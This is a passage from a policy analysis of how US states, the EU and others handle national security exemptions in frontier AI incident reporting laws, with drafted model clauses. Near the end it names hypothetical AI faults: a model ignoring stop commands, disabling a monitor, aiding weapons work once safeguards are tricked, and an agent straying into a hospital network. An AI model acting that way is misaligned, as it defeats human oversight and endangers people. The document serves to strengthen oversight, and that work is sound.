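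Some incidents involve organizations that the state laws don't cover. Palantir and the drone company may know more about a failure than anyone else, but the laws apply only to companies that train frontier models. This limit comes from the decision to regulate by computing power and has little to do with national security, although Illinois also excludes government bodies.

Only California's law lets a conflicting contract block a report. Among these cases, that clause matters if the classified fault injures someone, and it could matter after a military strike if the developer's contract with the Pentagon forbade disclosure. The clause will often protect national security, but it is not limited to that purpose.

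The remaining cause is that someone files a report but nobody passes it on. The AI Office would know about the stolen weights, but another developer with the same weakness in its storage software might not. An aviation authority could know about the injured walker without telling an AI regulator. Confidentiality rules contribute, but the larger problem is that the laws rarely require anyone to share a warning. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

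The White House's plan for overseeing the most powerful models also has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House intended to keep the plan itself secret and did not let company representatives photograph the final version when it presented it in August.

If the legislatures deleted every national security clause and changed nothing else, California would clearly gain one report among these six cases, about a classified fault that injured someone under a contract that forbade disclosure. If the legislatures instead kept the clauses but required reports of near misses and of thefts that hurt nobody, the states would learn of the arrest and the stolen weights, and probably of the classified fault. The national security clauses would then matter more than they do now, because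 they would block reports that the harm thresholds currently make unnecessary.

| Case | EU | California | New York and Illinois | Federal demand | Could the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test finds biological weapons capability | No incident report; signatories include the result in the Model Report to the AI Office by launch | No report | No report | Probably not covered | Yes, in summary, if a large developer releases the model |
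| User arrested before acting | No incident report; perhaps an updated Model Report | No report | No report | Probably covered: federal officials, immediately | Yes, through the criminal case |
| Foreign state steals weights, nobody hurt | Signatories tell the AI Office within 5 days; less certain for others | No report | No report | Almost certainly covered: federal officials, immediately | Only through an announcement, securities filing, prosecution or leak |
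| Military targeting system contributes to civilian deaths | None for the system; for the model, arguably the AI Office within 10 days of learning of its role | No report if the strike was lawful or a human meaningfully oversaw it | Same as California | Perhaps covered: federal officials, immediately | Yes, mainly through the press |
| Fault in a classified deployment and the civilian product | No incident report before harm; perhaps an updated Model Report with redactions | No report; if loss of control injures someone, Office of Emergency Services within 15 days unless a federal contract forbids it | No report; if loss of control injures someone, the state offices within 72 hours | Unclear before an incident occurs | Unlikely |
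| Dual-use drone software injures a bystander | Forestry use: aviation authority within 72 hours. Border police use: data protection authority within 15 days, from December 2027 | No report under the AI law; federal aviation regulator within 10 days | Same as California | Unclear | Yes, through the victim, the press or aviation records |

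## How to write a narrower exemption

Most weapons-relevant incidents never reach the harm threshold, so a legislature that wants to learn about them has to lower that threshold as well as narrow its national security clauses.

The wording of an exemption can affect what companies report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies also didn't report thefts when the thieves had taken the encryption key, which made the encryption useless. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. This is some evidence that companies exploit a loose exemption and that tightening it helps. However, data breaches are far more common than AI incidents, and complaints are an imperfect measure of harm,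 so a similar fall in AI harm is far from certain.

### Near misses and internal use

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026. The first two are to extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. For near misses, a state could add a sentence to its definition:

> "Critical safety incident" includes an event that would probably have caused a listed harm if no safeguard had worked and nobody had intervened.

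This would cover a user whom police arrest before he releases a nerve agent. Covering stolen weights requires a separate amendment that drops the injury requirement, because a thief may have no immediate plan to hurt anyone. Internal use matters more in the EU, where the AI Act exempts most testing before a model reaches the market. California already covers accidents inside a laboratory, but in most cases only if they hurt someone.

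The EU would also have to widen its list of harms. Herbosch and his co-author point out that "property" in the AI Act's definition seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, a break-in that damages only data is not a harm, so narrowly avoiding one would not count as a near miss.

A test that reveals a model's skill with biological weapons is harder to include in a definition of an incident, since no harm was imminent. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, offers a definition that would work for models already on the market. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled amateur find and exploit software flaws. Any later event that weakens a claim would be an incident,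 and the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a government agency. The weakness of this approach is that the developer writes the claims and could make them too vague to weaken easily.

The main drawback of covering near misses is the number of reports. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, an office would receive more than 80 reports of harmless incidents for each one that did major harm. That seems manageable for a handful of frontier developers, although the definition would have to exclude trivial errors.

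Other industries mostly keep near-miss reporting voluntary, and researchers agree that it should not lead to punishment. GovAI wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory but would also test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Voluntary schemes do not always attract companies. Only 23 of 800 American railroads joined a confidential scheme for reporting close calls. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells officials about a new capability or early test results. These briefings can be quicker and franker than a form, but the developer decides whether to give one.

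### Excluding a purpose or an actor

An exemption for an actor, such as the armed forces, is easy to check, but it covers even an army's payroll software and may miss contractors. An exemption for a purpose covers contractors, but often only the user knows the purpose. The EU based its exemption on purpose, in a clause that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law criticised as too wide. The American states exempted an actor, the federal government, but only when it acts lawfully, which a developer can rarely determine.

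A draft can require both an actor and a purpose, and ask for something in writing:

> The duty to report does not apply to harm that arises solely from a military or intelligence operation of a listed agency, if the agency has confirmed this to the developer in writing.

Requiring a letter from the agency would prevent a developer from exempting itself on a guess. The reporting law would cover the federal payroll system and a civilian department that wanted to avoid embarrassment. The developer would have to keep the letter for as long as it keeps other safety records, so that a court could examine it later if the law allowed.

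The clause creates some administrative work, and it depends on a letter from a federal agency that may not respond. A state cannot order the agency to write one, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government directly. Without a letter, the developer would have to file whatever it could lawfully disclose.

The list of agencies need only name departments whose existence is public, such as the Department of Defense, and a letter can itself be classified and kept in a secure room at the company. Security officials might still object that the list and the letters would reveal secret work. Their objection is stronger when a company's relationship with an agency is itself secret, and the letter might then have to stay with the agency.

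### How South Korea and the Council of Europe draw the line

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or national security, and leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which AI qualifies. The government therefore has to define the exemption in advance, whereas European providers mostly classify their own products. The Korean approach gives companies more certainty, but the government can widen the exemption by decree without a vote in parliament.

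The Korean act is a limited model for incident reporting. Operators of the largest models must set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and send the results of their risk management to the responsible ministry, but they don't have to report each incident. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so there is no evidence yet of how the exclusion works when operators face fines.

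The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence completely. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, but on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The EU AI Act attaches no such condition to its national security exclusion.

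That condition could be useful in a reporting law, but only if someone can enforce it. The convention does not assign an independent inspector to test a state's claim, and it does not require companies to report incidents to a regulator. The convention is also too new for anyone to know whether the condition restrains governments. Separating defence from national security still seems worth copying, because the case for excluding battlefield weapons is stronger than the case for excluding domestic surveillance.

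### A report to a cleared official

Instead of excusing a developer from reporting, a law can change who receives the report:

> A developer that would have to file a report if not for the national security exclusion must send it, within the same time limit, to a named official with the necessary security clearance.

A narrower exemption would replace the scope exclusion with a confidentiality exemption, so incidents would still be reported, but the reports would be confidential. If a military AI agent strayed into a hospital network, someone outside the operation would learn about it and could ask whether other customers were at risk.

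The choice of official matters because the Pentagon, which has the clearances, also buys and uses the systems. American aviation offers a better precedent. According to Wei and Heim, the Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and pilots and others came to trust the system. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. For military AI, an inspector general, a government watchdog with access to secrets, would be closer to NASA's position than a procurement office.

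Such an official needs the power to act on reports as well as a secure place to keep them. Ortega would let the receiving agency examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures. GovAI similarly recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by checks that the developer has carried out its plan to fix the failure. At a minimum, the official should be able to warn civilian users about a fault without revealing where it appeared.

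Letting one office that already handles secrets read the report adds little risk of a leak, especially if its staff read it at the agency. The usual objection, that every extra reader might leak, applies more strongly to involving 50 state governments. A federal programme has given some state officials clearances since 2010, but the agency that owns a secret must also agree that the person needs to know it.

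Congress would therefore have to decide whether to use a cleared official, as would national parliaments in the EU, where the treaty leaves national security to the member states. A US state legislature could instead require a notice saying only that the developer has withheld a report under the exclusion. In rare cases even a notice might reveal too much, and federal secrecy law would then override the notice requirement.

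The main difficulty with this choice is staffing. Security clearances take months, few of the staff will understand both AI and weapons, and they may wait a long time for a first report.

### A copy for the civil authority

New York already requires developers that follow a designated federal standard to send the state copies of their federal reports, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). A broader version would apply whenever a developer reports to the federal government, for instance in response to the White House demand of October 2026:

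> A developer that reports an incident to a federal agency must send the state office a copy at the same time, omitting only what federal law forbids it to disclose and marking each omission.

California would then learn of an accident in San Jose from the company involved. The office would see from the marks that something was missing and could ask the federal agency about it.

Sending a copy of a report costs the developer almost nothing, but storing copies securely in several states costs more. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a platform financial regulators already have. This suits New York, whose AI office is part of its financial regulator, but California's emergency office would be new to the platform.

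Federal officials could object that companies will tell them less if a state attorney general reads every word. The objection is serious because California has already sued OpenAI over its incidents. A legislature could answer it by barring the state from using the copy itself as evidence but letting it prove the same facts from other sources. Companies would still worry that investigators had used the copy to work out where to look.

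A state copy rule might also be short-lived. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that has its own duty to report critical safety incidents and would, for three years, restrict state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The bill's prospects are uncertain, but if Congress passed something similar, a copy rule would be safest in the federal act.

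### What the federal cyber incident law does instead

CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, has no general exclusion for national security. Operators will have to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA's proposed rule explicitly covers certain defence contractors.

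Congress protected sensitive information by restricting how reports can be disclosed and used after companies file them. The reports are exempt from federal and state public records laws. Governments generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained solely through a report, and litigants cannot use the report as evidence.

CIRCIA also makes the government do much of the sharing. A federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. A company may skip the report to CISA if it already gives another agency much the same information in much the same time, but only once the two agencies have agreed on how to share it. California's rule on federal standards has no such safeguard. A legislature could add one by letting companies report to a federal agency instead only if that agency has signed an agreement to forward the reports.

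Nobody can yet tell whether CIRCIA's design works, because the duty to report has not begun. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) wrote in September that the final rule might be taking shape, more than two years after the proposal. CISA had aimed to finish the rule that month but did not. Congress had left it largely to CISA to decide who must report and what they must report. An AI law that did the same could go years without a single report, so the main definitions probably belong in the statute.

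Reports from victims of AI incidents would also require a way to trace the model involved. GovAI recommends more reliable agent attribution, which means establishing which agent acted and who was running it.

### A civilian fault found in secret work

When a developer's cleared staff discover during classified work that a model ignores commands to stop, the hospital that uses the same model has an obvious interest in knowing. The duty to report can attach to the civilian product:

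> If a developer learns from any source that a product it supplies to civilian users has a fault likely to cause a listed harm, it must report the fault within 72 hours. It need not disclose how, where or for whom it found the fault.

The words "from any source" also make the clause easier to defend in court, because they apply the same duty to a fault found at an intelligence agency as to one found at a bank. A state may not single out the federal government's contractors for worse treatment. In 2022 the US Supreme Court struck down a Washington state workers' compensation law that applied only to federal contract workers at one nuclear site.

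The term "fault" needs defining, because every large model makes mistakes. Wei and Heim report that when American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed. A law should therefore list the faults it means, such as ignoring a stop command, disabling a monitor, or giving expert help with a listed weapon when a user tries a known trick to get around the model's safeguards.

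An intelligence agency might object that an enemy can learn how to disrupt a system the agency is still using, even from a report with no source. That can justify a delay while the developer repairs both versions. US securities law provides a workable model. A listed company can delay disclosing a cyberattack, initially for up to 30 days, if the Attorney General justifies the delay in writing. In 2024 the Justice Department twice allowed AT&T to delay disclosing that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers, and AT&T announced the theft that July.

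An AI law could go further and delay only publication and warnings to customers, while still requiring the developer to report to a cleared official on time. But 30 days is a long delay if the fault could kill a patient, so the developer should then have to switch off the affected function or warn the hospital in general terms.

### Later release and a count of what is missing

A law could replace permanent secrecy with a set date for release:

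> The office must publish each incident report two years after receiving it. It may withhold only passages that a named official finds, in writing, would still create a specific danger if published. The official must review each finding every two years.

The choice of two years is a judgement without evidence behind it. The period should usually be long enough for a software flaw to be repaired, and short enough that voters and researchers can learn of an incident while the same companies and officials are around to answer for it. If the legislature wants companies to be candid, it should apply the clause only to reports filed after the change.

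The exception for passages covers information that stays dangerous as it ages, such as instructions for a nerve agent. American rules on state secrets provide a precedent. Under a 2009 executive order, most classified records of permanent historical value become public automatically after 25 years, but agencies can withhold information that would help someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction. The office could require developers to put technical detail in a separate annex, so that officials are less likely to miss a dangerous sentence.

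Sorting each report when it arrives would make the later review easier. In Carnegie's November 2026 report on California's law, Ziosi and her colleagues say the triage of incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. On the day a report arrives, an official will know why a passage should be marked public, shareable with agencies or dangerous, but probably won't remember two years later. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one person with relevant experience.

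AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. By that argument, secrecy does more harm under these laws than in a field like aviation, where inspectors and technical standards remain even if a report stays private.

For incidents that must stay secret longer, the public can at least learn roughly how many there are:

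> The annual summary must give, as ranges, the number of incidents the office left out on national security grounds and the number of notices of withheld reports it received.

A count would help readers tell a year with few incidents from one in which incidents were kept secret, and it would add a few lines to a document that California must produce anyway. State of California already lists due dates for the summary up to 2038, with a space beside each for a link to the report.

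Publishing exact numbers could do damage when incidents are rare, since a change from zero to one in the year of a known operation might confirm a suspicion. Reporting in bands helps if the lowest band includes zero, as "fewer than five" does. Since 2015, American companies have been able to use similar bands, such as 0 to 499, to publish how many secret national security demands for customer data they receive. But California might report "fewer than five" for a decade, leaving readers unable to tell whether any incidents had occurred. An office could add the totals over several years, which would eventually distinguish a few incidents each year from none.

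### A test for judging a draft

A legislator can test any draft by asking three questions about each kind of incident it is supposed to cover.

1. Who learns of it? The answer should name an office outside the company and, if a government agency was using the system, outside that agency too.
2. How soon? A deadline that runs from discovery allows for an honest mistake but rewards a company that doesn't look.
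3. Who checks a claim of national security? It should be someone other than the person making the claim, with access to the facts.

A deadline cannot shorten the time a developer takes to notice an incident, and that time made up most of the delay in the Philadelphia case Hoefer describes. Shortening it depends on monitoring and on letting outsiders file reports. A law should also require a first report before the investigation is complete. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Australian breach and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own inquiry.

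Checking a claim requires evidence that may be years old. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws require reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. For a national security claim, that data should include the agency's letter, the model version and the activity logs, stored securely if classified.

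Here is how the model clauses would apply to four incidents if Congress had created the cleared official and every state used a 72-hour deadline.

| Incident | Who learns, and how soon | Who checks a claim of national security |
|---|---|---|
| User gets help with a nerve agent; police arrest him first | State office, within 72 hours of the developer learning of it | The official who decides what to publish after two years |
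| Foreign state steals weights, nobody hurt | State office, within 72 hours of discovery | The official who decides what to publish after two years |
| Military targeting system contributes to civilian deaths | Cleared official, within 72 hours of the developer learning of its model's role; the state gets at most a notice | The cleared official |
| Classified work reveals a fault in a hospital product | State office, within 72 hours; customers, up to 30 days later if an official approves a delay | The official who approves the delay |

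The narrower exemption is still weakest in the targeting case, because the developer may not learn what its model did. The cleared official would then receive nothing unless Congress also required the armed forces to report. The same is true of a fault that an agency's staff find and keep to themselves.
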